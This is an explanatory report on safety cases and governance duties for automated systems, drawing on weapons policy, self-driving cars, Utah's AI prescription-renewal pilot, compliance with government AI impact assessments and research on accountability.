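A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain extended the method to offshore oil and gas after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator chooses how to control the dangers but must explain why its controls are enough, and the regulator must accept the explanation before the platform can operate.

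Engineers often divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose that caseworkers at the benefits agency read every message from claimants and phone anyone in immediate danger, such as a diabetic who cannot afford insulin. The agency wants an AI agent to decide which messages are emergencies. Part of its safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | The agent misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies in written English messages |
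| **Argument** | It missed none in a large test, the test messages resemble those it will receive, and it passes anything unreadable or in another language to a caseworker |
| **Evidence** | Results on 3,000 past emergencies; a comparison of those messages with this year's; records of what the agent did with blurred scans and messages in Spanish |

The agency needs 3,000 emergencies because an agent that missed 1 in 1,000 would get through that many without a miss only about 5% of the time. Having no misses is therefore good evidence that the true miss rate is lower. If the agent missed one, the agency would need about 4,700 emergencies in total to make the same claim with the same confidence.

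Laying out the argument helps a sceptic find its weak points. The 3,000 emergencies are the ones that caseworkers recognised, so the test does not measure whether the agent would catch those that people overlooked. The claim also does not cover whether anyone phones the claimant in time. The table does not include the agency's reason for wanting the agent to read the messages. An agency could write an excellent safety case for a system it did not need, which is why radiation law treats justification separately.

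### The Nimrod problem

The organisation seeking approval usually writes the safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading the reports. Haddon-Cave concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

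Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method itself encourages this failure. People who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could cause harm.

Defenders of safety cases reply that engineers who approve a system without a written argument have the same bias and leave less for anyone to check. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and call them "risk cases". Some engineers now write possible objections into the case and answer each one. The benefits agency could go further and pay outsiders to spend a month looking for emergencies that its agent misses. This would probably do more good than adding another hundred pages to the safety case, provided the outsiders did not need to please the agency to get their next contract.

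### Two reviews for an autonomous weapon

The United States requires senior officials to approve some weapons that choose their own targets. The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must still be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

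The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes two rounds of approval under this policy. The department's head of policy, its head of research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development. A second approval is required before the armed forces field it, with the head of acquisition replacing the head of research. The early review is sensible because it is easier to refuse a proposal than a finished weapon the department has spent years paying for.

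By the second review, the weapon's sponsors have to show that it works as intended in realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts. They also have to show that it stays within the time and area the commander intended, and that if it can't, it stops or prompts an operator for instructions. The officials decide how much evidence is enough. The 2023 text sets no maximum error rate and does not require a comparison with soldiers doing the same job.

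Many weapons never go through the review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive it for "urgent military need". Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version of the policy also exempts some supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles, if they target equipment, not people. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), a department spokesperson said in 2019, seven years after the policy began, that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The policy may still have affected how weapons were designed, since designers could avoid the review by having an operator choose each target. But the review's early history gives no evidence that the officials would refuse a weapon that someone powerful wanted.

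*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the 2023 text within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted the memorandum's aim to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and Gallego warned against shorter testing and weaker human judgment. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described a detailed Senate draft and a House draft that left more to the Pentagon. Another provision, in the U.S. Congress' *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires notice of waivers.

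Much of the dispute is about what counts as a weapon. CSIS wants the definition to include software that combines sensor data, picks targets and decides when to strike, even if a separate drone carries the explosive. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours updating the present definitions. The benefits agency has a similar problem, because reviewers who examine only the program that sends the refusal letter may overlook the one that decided which medical evidence mattered.

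### As safe as which driver?

Self-driving cars have a better human baseline, because governments count crashes. But the average driver is a poor standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A car could match it and still hit a child whom an attentive driver would have avoided. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 therefore aims for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". A minister will authorise vehicles for stated places and circumstances. In 2025 the government aimed to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

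A United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping compares the car with a simulated careful driver. When another car cuts in, the simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes hard. The automated car must avoid any collision that this driver would avoid. The test is precise, but it can cover only the situations that somebody thought to simulate.

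Driving on real roads covers more situations but takes a long time to produce an answer. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the American rate, then 1.09 per 100 million miles. The arithmetic is the same as for the 3,000 emergencies. EU rules from 2022 suggest a threshold of one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing with the same confidence that a fleet meets it would take about 30 million hours without a death, or about four years for 1,000 cars that run 20 hours a day.

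Companies mostly publish figures on less serious crashes, which happen often enough to compare sooner. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found around 80% fewer crashes causing injury than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. Waymo made the comparison itself and had to adjust for minor crashes that people never report, but the difference is too large for such adjustments to explain easily.

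No American federal agency has to approve a self-driving system before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, and the safety regulator can investigate and seek recalls afterwards. California does require permits, first for testing with a driver on board, then for testing without one, and finally for public use. In October 2023 the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Three weeks earlier, a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. The state suspended the permits partly because it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service at the end of 2024.

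Good overall figures can also hide a particular fault. By late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and the company recalled its software that December. The police can correct a human driver who makes this mistake, but a fault in shared software stays in every car until the company fixes it.

### Utah's first 250 patients

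Utah is testing whether an AI system can renew prescriptions, a decision that licensed clinicians normally make. The company Doctronic runs the system, and the state waived the rules that would have blocked it. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months. The patient proves who she is and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks a prescription database, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a treatment, change one or renew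 a controlled drug, and the state approved a list of permitted medicines. Doctors gradually do less of the checking:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| **Two** | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| **Three** | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Doctronic gives real reasons for automating in its proposal, which forms part of the agreement. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of their area, renewals take up doctors' time, and people miss doses when they run out. Doctronic adds that the state had already let more professions prescribe without solving the problem. But the proposal does not consider longer prescriptions, which would need no AI. One article it cites on the burden of renewals has a title saying that doctors could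 save two hours a day with annual prescriptions.

The threshold for moving between phases is vague. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before phase two. The agreement lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no pass mark for any of them. Another measure is the share of requests the system approves, which could rise because the system is approving requests it should refuse.

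Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. At the reported rates, the system would recommend renewal for 720 of every 1,000 requests. The first doctor to review these recommendations would object to about 65. A second doctor would review the objections, leaving about 22 renewals that neither doctor supported. The system would send the other 280 requests to doctors, who would consider about 87 of these referrals overcautious.

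These figures are encouraging for a system that doctors are still checking, but they may overstate its performance. The second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first objected, so the second review could raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they may have been inclined to accept a recommendation they had already seen. Having them decide before seeing it would have been a better test. The state has since started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. That is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, though two doctors can agree on a renewal that harms the patient.

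Phase one is also too small to rule out rare harm. If none of the first 250 patients suffered a serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If none of the 1,250 patients in the first two phases did, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about one patient in 400. Phase three would catch few of the remaining errors. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and two are dangerous, doctors who review a random 5% will miss both in nine months out of ten. The company would have to learn of the harm from patients, pharmacists or hospitals.

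The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), the body best placed to spot such problems, complained in April that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch, and recommended suspending it immediately. It argued that each renewal needs a clinical reassessment, because otherwise patients can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce replied that other medical professionals had reviewed the plan, that doctors were still approving every renewal, and that the board's role was advisory. Officials and the board have since set up a joint working group.

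The pilot has changed in response to what officials learned. In May, the state office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the system should need access to a patient's existing health record, and compared that access with what clinicians usually know when they renew a prescription. The presentation to the board lists stricter record requirements and the removal of one drug. The state can also end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

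About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit, because most measurements of benefit would come in later phases. Radiation protection, by contrast, requires the benefit to be shown first. Starting before the benefit is shown is reasonable for a small trial, but it would be harder to defend if the state made the waiver permanent before the results arrived.

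Utah has expanded its programme even though the first pilot was still in phase one seven months after launch. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by four companies and the involvement of two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health. One newly authorised system can issue first prescriptions for acne, though *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (KLIF, 2026) notes that doctors must review every case. The state is therefore starting to hand more work to AI before the first pilot has shown what happens when doctors are less involved.

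### What an office can borrow

The benefits agency could copy the staged handover almost directly. A caseworker would at first approve every decision, then review each one soon after it was made, and finally check only a sample. The agency should write down the pass mark for each stage before it sees any results, and say what would send the agent back a stage. It should also check more refusals than approvals, since wrongful refusals do more harm.

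Limiting the system to a narrow range of cases would transfer too. Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions from a fixed list, and a self-driving taxi stays within an approved area. The disability agent could begin by continuing payments to people whose condition is permanent and whose circumstances have not changed. A mistake would usually lose the agency some money without cutting off the claimant's income. First claims are harder to limit in this way because people apply with combinations of illnesses and their doctors send evidence in different forms.

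Harm is harder to measure in office work. A car crash leaves damage and usually a report, but someone who wrongly loses a benefit and does not appeal looks the same in the agency's records as someone who was never entitled to it. To find these errors, the agency would need experienced officials to decide a sample of claims again, and even they would sometimes disagree, as Utah's doctors did.

Few offices have anyone like the nuclear inspectors, who understand the technology and can keep a reactor switched off. Benefits agencies answer to courts, auditors and ombudsmen, most of whom get involved only after the decision. Utah's experience suggests that overseers need power as well as expertise, since its medical board had plenty of expertise but no power to stop the pilot.

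A regulator's power to refuse an agent also depends on having an alternative. When California suspended Cruise, passengers could take another taxi. If Utah ended its pilot, doctors could resume renewing the prescriptions, as they do for everyone else. But a regulator will hesitate to switch off a benefits agency's agent if most of the caseworkers have gone. The agency should therefore keep enough trained caseworkers to take over until the agent has passed the final stage. This would postpone most of the savings, so the agency should include the extra salaries in its initial case for automating.

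## Do organisations comply with these duties?

Many organisations do not comply, though it is hard to say how many. If a benefits agency switches on its AI agent without an impact assessment, outsiders may never learn whether it broke the rule or decided that the rule did not apply. The published counts from Canada, Europe and the United States are mostly low, but a low count can reflect either non-compliance or decisions that the rule did not apply.

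### Canada's 22 assessments

Canada's directive took effect in April 2019. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper finding that only one assessment existed, which the Treasury Board had submitted under its own rule. Bitar and colleagues counted five at the time of the third review, on which outside experts commented in 2022. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* later put the number at 18, and Kaye put it at 22 in August 2024. Departments have continued to publish assessments on the Open Government Portal. In August 2025, for example, the immigration department posted one for the facial recognition it uses to help detect passport fraud.

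In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). The register covers 409 systems at 42 organisations. Even if departments had doubled the number of assessments since August 2024, there would be only about one assessment for every nine systems.

This comparison makes Canada look worse than it is, because the directive covers only systems that make or assist administrative decisions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry in the register and found that 44% of the systems were still in development and 39% were in production. About 86% were for government employees, and many of these search documents, translate or answer questions. One assistant that the OECD describes explains the rules on travel expenses to public servants,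 a use that needs no justification.

However, a tool for employees can still affect the public, because the officers who decide visa applications are employees. The border agency's Fuzzy Search tool, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register. According to Das and colleagues, the tool's entry contains almost no information about how officers use the flags. They also noted that few entries had a completed assessment. To calculate a compliance rate, somebody would have to work out which of the 409 systems needed an assessment.

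In another count cited by Das and colleagues, the Starling Centre at Western University found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools. Some of those tools are used outside the federal departments that the directive binds, so the 4% figure also understates compliance.

The register also has gaps. It does not name Chinook, software that immigration officers use to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits. Das and colleagues could not tell whether the government had left Chinook out or described it under another name. The immigration department has said that Chinook displays applicants' information, does not use AI and does not recommend decisions. But Canada's guidance says that even a summary can assist an officer's judgment, so the directive's wording might well cover Chinook. Chinook's age helped exempt it, because the directive at first applied only to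 systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. According to *SCITUS* (2026), which proposes a way to meet Canadian and American AI rules together, existing systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

The same department, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), has the best compliance record on paper. In *CIMM* (2023), an answer to a question in Parliament, IRCC said that it had published seven assessments, more than any other department, and had received a perfect score for compliance in the government's management review. It also said that nobody had found the department or any employee in breach of the directive.

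All seven systems scored Level II, including tools that sort visa applications, help process refugee sponsorships and look for trends in suspected fraud. Level II is the highest level that needs neither a final human decision nor a deputy head's approval. The scores may all be correct, since some of the tools only approve straightforward cases and leave the rest to officers. But the department scores its own systems, so the results do not show whether its staff answered neutrally or aimed for Level II.

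Bitar and colleagues wrote that ignoring the directive can lead to anything from training to financial penalties for officials, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action by the time of their review. They blamed the low number of assessments partly on the exemption for older systems and on the pandemic, which had drawn staff away. They also thought many institutions might not have known about the directive. These were fair excuses in 2022 but are much weaker now.

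Publishing an assessment also does not guarantee its quality. Benoit Deshaies, an official who helps oversee the process, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. IT departments often wrote the early ones without lawyers or people who knew the programme. Departments do better when they consult his team, but they are not required to.

### Counts from the Netherlands and Britain

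An auditor can get a better count by asking organisations for all their systems, including those with no paperwork. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2024 for *Focus on AI in central government*. Seventy organisations reported 433 AI systems. They had not assessed the risks of more than half, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms.

Unlike the Canadian figures, the Dutch figures include the total number of systems. They do not measure how often the government broke the law, because many of the systems were experiments or office tools and no general law yet required an assessment of each one. But it is reasonable to expect a government to know the risks of its own software, and the Dutch government had not assessed the risks of most of these systems.

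In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported that departments and other bodies had published only 33 records under the transparency standard by January 2025. The standard had then been mandatory for central departments for almost a year. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, 37% of the 87 public bodies that responded (about 32) were already using AI. Many of their tools may not have needed a record and, as in Canada, the number that did is unknown.

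### What happened on 3 April 2026

The United States offers a stricter test because OMB gave agencies until 3 April 2026 to bring their high-impact AI into compliance or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and checked their answers against their published inventories of AI uses.

| Agency | What it reported or published around the deadline |
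|---|---|
| **Veterans Affairs** | Filled in the compliance details for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to development or retired them |
| **Labor** | Said it complied and had paused or ended anything that did not; listed one high-impact use |
| **NASA** | Said it complied, but its inventory showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| **State** | Retired one pilot; gave no information about appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
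| **Environmental Protection Agency** | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; had not met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| **Energy** | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| **National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration** | Identified no high-impact uses |
| **Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation** | Posted no updated inventory |

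The deadline had some effect. Labor says it paused or ended uses that did not meet the rules, and Veterans Affairs withdrew or retired four. However, none of these agencies named an important system that it gave up because it could not comply. The State Department retired its pilot, but a spokesperson said the department had decommissioned nothing, so the pilot may simply have finished.

Veterans Affairs seems to have done the most work. Its 90 uses include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies and breast examinations, where a mistake could delay a cancer diagnosis. But a completed field in an inventory shows only that somebody wrote an answer. NASA's entries were more informative in one respect, because the agency acknowledged what was missing.

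The five departments at the bottom of the table may have done more than they published. FedScoop could see only what agencies posted or told its reporters, and a department could have tested its systems without updating its inventory. Homeland Security had also been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, noted that similar requirements dated from March 2024.

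Agencies' written plans were a poor guide to which of them would be ready. In autumn 2025, FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* compared about 20 agencies' plans for complying with the memorandum. The Department of Transportation's plan was among the most detailed, describing a committee that advised on effects on safety and rights, and a compulsory database to track high-impact systems and waivers. Six months later, the department was one of the five that had posted nothing.

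Agencies rarely asked for waivers. Most of the 2025 plans explained how a chief AI officer could grant one, but no agency confirmed granting any. Around the April deadline, FedScoop found one in use, at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. The waiver excused a document search tool from independent review, although the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

A low number of waivers might mean that agencies found the safeguards manageable, or that they reclassified systems instead. An agency has little reason to justify a waiver in writing if it can avoid all the minimum practices by deciding that a system is not high-impact.

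The Energy Department's decision may nevertheless have been right. The two uses it reclassified were Microsoft's Copilot assistant and a tool for building similar assistants, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Most people use such software to draft emails and summarise documents, and whoever first called it high-impact was probably being cautious. But the change appeared in the April inventory, when the label was about to become burdensome. A sentence explaining the change would have let readers judge whether the department had corrected a mistake or avoided a duty.

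### "Principal basis"

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) encouraged agencies to use the high-impact label less, in a memo on AI in federal hiring covered by FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Under OMB's rules, agencies presume that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for employment decisions. OPM concluded that several common uses, including AI that evaluates applicants, generally do not meet this description. It reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic and then adopts the AI's work, the official's review is the basis of the decision.

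OPM wrote the memo because "overly cautious" agencies had assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact, according to its chief information officer, Adam Starr. He also thought that AI combined with human judgment led to better results. Anex-Ries welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to the treatment of applicants. Software can assess a candidate, summarise her record and recommend rejecting her without being subject to the safeguards, because a person signs the decision.

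OPM's argument works only if the review is independent, and that is hard to combine with saving time. Suppose a manager has 400 applications. If she reads them all before looking at the AI's ranking, the ranking is a second opinion, but it has saved her no work. If she reads only the AI's top 20, she has reviewed those independently, but the AI has in practice rejected the other 380. The minimum practices include testing and monitoring for harm, which might reveal that the AI was ranking good candidates too low. But an agency that relies on the manager's review to avoid the label does not have to do either.

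OPM says it respects OMB's instruction to judge the AI's output regardless of human oversight, because what matters is that the official supplies a separate justification, not that an official is present. The distinction makes sense in principle, but in the benefits agency it would depend on whether the caseworker who approves a refusal every ninety seconds had her own reason or had adopted the agent's.

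The Small Business Administration, which lends to small firms and guarantees their loans, had already gone further than OPM's reasoning seems to allow. It was one of the three agencies in the table that identified no high-impact uses. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), its inspector general reported in September that the agency had no process for identifying them. The agency was also running a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans and had left the pilot off its inventory. The inspector general believed the pilot was high-impact. Managers disagreed, although the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

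OMB presumes that fraud detection is high-impact, so the inspector general has the stronger case. If the software wrongly flags a business owner, that owner could face an investigation, even if a person decides whether to open it. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to create a process for identifying high-impact uses. Its deputy chief information officer said the agency was still building the structures that the rules require.

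Immigration agents at the Department of Homeland Security use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and match their faces and other features against a database. In October 2026, six months after the deadline, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concluded that the department and its immigration enforcement agency had not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards.

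### New York's missing audits

New York City began to enforce Local Law 144 in July 2023. Under the law, a private employer that uses an automated tool to help choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The employer does not have to justify using the tool, but the law is a useful comparison because employers decide for themselves whether it applies to them and may be tempted to decide that it does not.

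The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrowed this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors. An employer that counts the software's score for 40% and an interview for 60% therefore needs no audit, even if the score decides most cases.

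For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not conclude that the 373 employers without a posted audit had broken the law, because some did not use automated hiring tools and others could have decided that their tools fell outside the law's definition. The term "null compliance" describes this result, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an employer is obeying the law or evading it.

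The audits that employers did publish looked good. Auditors compare how often a tool selects people from each group with how often it selects people from the most successful group. If it picks 30% of men and 27% of women, the ratio for women is 0.9. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair. But an employer with a bad result also had a strong reason to decide that the law did not apply, since publishing the audit could help a rejected candidate sue.

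The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, reported that the department enforcing the law had received two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential breaches. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work, because candidates cannot complain about software that nobody has told them about.

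Canada's directive, OMB's memorandum and New York's law all let an organisation make the first decision about whether the rules cover its own system. They differ in how easily the organisation can avoid the rules by calling the system advisory. Canada's directive is the hardest to avoid because it covers anything that assists judgment. New York's law is the easiest because an employer can fall outside it by giving the software less weight, without changing the software.

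### Starting first

An organisation can also deploy a system first and write the assessment later. Canada's immigration department began using analytics to sort visitor visa applications from China and India in 2018, before the directive existed. The department published its assessment of the tool on 21 January 2022, as it extended the sorting to applicants from other countries. This did not breach the directive, which did not cover older systems, but the assessment came too late to influence whether the department adopted the method.

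Departments published assessments late partly because of the directive itself. Bitar and colleagues found that it did not make clear when departments had to release an assessment, and the current rule, which requires publication before launch, followed their recommendation.

The American deadline applied only to systems that were already running. Late assessment was unavoidable for AI that agencies had bought before the rules, and it can still reveal faults. But officials are less likely to question whether the agency should have automated at all, because if they admit that a system was unnecessary, they have to explain the money already spent. Veterans Affairs had four withdrawals compared with 90 completed entries, which fits this pattern but would also fit a department that had chosen most of its tools well.

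Pilots make it harder to tell when a full justification is due. The Small Business Administration signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir in January 2026 for what contracting documents called a fraud prevention "pilot and bootcamp". In July it said it was expanding the work. An agency has to produce a full justification at some point between a small trial and a permanent service, but it will rarely notice that point unless somebody set a date or a number of cases at the start.

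### Borrowing the vendor's answers

An agency can meet its deadline and still learn little about the system if the vendor supplies the answers. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form that American state and local governments give to companies that want to sell them AI. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, and has 23 open-ended questions about the system, its data, its testing and its intended use. They interviewed 19 vendors and public servants and scored 39 completed forms on a scale of 1 to 3.

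Vendors described the purpose of their products quite well, and 16 forms received full marks for this. But 22 forms contained little or no relevant information about training data. In one, the vendor stated only that it had used proprietary methods to collect the data. Ten more included the type of data but rarely its source, and the other seven had substantial answers.

The forms reported performance just as badly. Twenty-one of the 39 gave no results, although 18 of those named a measure, such as accuracy. One vendor that did give a number claimed 90% accuracy in internal testing. An agency can't tell much from that figure unless it knows what the vendor tested. An accuracy of 90% would be poor on simple questions about office hours, but on difficult disability claims it might be better than the caseworkers' accuracy.

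The vendors were more forthcoming about benefits. One reported that its product cut the time needed to write reports by 70–90%. An official filling in a form that asks why her agency wants to automate could copy this figure into the box for expected benefits. She would then have given a specific, measurable reason that nobody in her agency had checked. Kuehnert and colleagues did not trace whether officials copied such claims into their assessments. But the coalition's reviewers mainly check that a form is complete, and some of the officials who read it lack the technical knowledge to question the answers.

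Vendors are probably less open on these forms than they would be elsewhere. The forms are voluntary, and the coalition publishes many of them in a searchable list, so companies worry about competitors and lawsuits and use the list to advertise. One official got a more candid answer once the vendor trusted that she was not trying to catch it out. A buyer can also require disclosure in the contract, or test the product on its own files. Testing is better for the benefits agency, since even an honest vendor cannot know how its agent will perform on claims from that agency's doctors and claimants.

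### Why agencies fall behind

Some of the missing paperwork has innocent explanations. In the 2025 plans that FedScoop compared, agencies said the obstacles to using AI included poor data, old computer systems, too few people with AI skills and a lack of resources. The same shortages make it hard to test AI properly. A department needs people who can design a trial, people who know the law and people who know the work, and it may have just lost them to budget cuts. The Interior Department also said that its staff used "AI" to mean different things, which had caused confusion. A department that can't agree on what counts as AI will not produce a reliable list of the systems that need an assessment.

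The burden also falls more heavily on agencies that label more of their uses as high-impact. Veterans Affairs gave that label to 90 deployed uses, so it has 90 sets of tests, assessments and appeal procedures to maintain. An agency that labels none avoids this work and attracts less attention, at least until an inspector general investigates. Judging agencies by their number of failures can therefore penalise the wrong one, because an agency with 90 declared systems and three late assessments looks worse than one that declared nothing.

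Many systems are minor, such as translation software, and demanding a full justification for each would take up the time of the few specialists who should be examining the agent that stops people's payments. A better approach would require only a sentence or two for each system that the agency considers exempt, stating what the system does, who acts on its output and why the duty does not apply. The agency would publish these statements alongside its full assessments, so that whenever an assessment was missing, people could see the reason and dispute it.

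An auditor could then check the exemptions without reading them all. Suppose the benefits agency lists 200 AI systems and classifies 195 as minor. If it has misclassified one in ten of those, an auditor who examines 30 of the 195 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. The audit might take a few weeks, and an agency that expected such an audit would think harder before deciding that its disability agent only gives advice.

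## Does having to justify a decision change it?

An agency can file its assessment on time and still do exactly what it had planned. Supporters of a duty to justify automation expect that officials who must explain themselves will think harder, notice weak plans, and change or drop them. Psychologists have been testing whether people think harder when they must explain themselves since the 1980s, and the US government has required written reasons for dams, motorways and regulations for even longer. There is much less evidence on AI.

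### Thinking before taking a position

Psychologists define accountability as the expectation that one may have to justify one's views or actions to others. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability makes people more self-critical only under certain conditions. People have to learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know what their audience thinks. They also have to believe that the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about accuracy and sound reasoning than about a particular result. Otherwise they tend to say what the audience wants to hear or defend what they have already done. Philip Tetlock said in an interview, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), that most forms of accountability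 do not improve people's judgment.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment that produced all three reactions. The researchers asked 325 people about affirmative action quotas, university tuition fees, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. They promised some people anonymity and told the others to expect to justify their views to another participant, who was described as liberal, described as conservative or not described. Some people wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the rest wrote them down afterwards. Trained readers then scored the thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7, giving 1 to a one-sided passage and 3 to a passage that recognised two sides of the question without connecting them.

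| Audience | Average score when people wrote their thoughts first | Average score when people took a position first |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| **Views unknown** | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| **Liberal** | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| **Conservative** | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting an unknown audience raised people's scores for considering several sides of a question by half a point when they thought first, and lowered them by a quarter of a point when they had already taken a position. People who knew their audience's politics and thought first shifted their stated views towards the audience's. Even the best group averaged well below 3, so the improvement was modest. A higher score also doesn't show that someone made a better decision, because people can consider several sides and still decide badly.

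Everyone who expected to justify their views knew from the start that they would have to, but the people who took a position first still went on to defend it. Early warning is therefore not enough. If a minister announces in March that the benefits agency will use an AI agent to decide disability claims, and the project team writes the justification in June, the team is defending the minister's announcement, even if it has known for a year that it would have to write a justification.

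Officials also tend to know what their audience wants, as when the minister has promised savings and the form lists the acceptable reasons. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about an advertisement, with staff from several advertising agencies taking part. The study found that accountability could lead people to stress information their own constituency would accept, even when other information was more accurate. A manager who answers to the finance director might likewise emphasize salaries saved and say little about wrongful refusals.

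### Weaker results since

Some later work supports the original findings. In *The de-escalation of commitment*, Moser, Wolff and Kraft (2013) found that people were less inclined to persist with a failing course of action if, before deciding, they expected to answer to an audience whose views they did not know.

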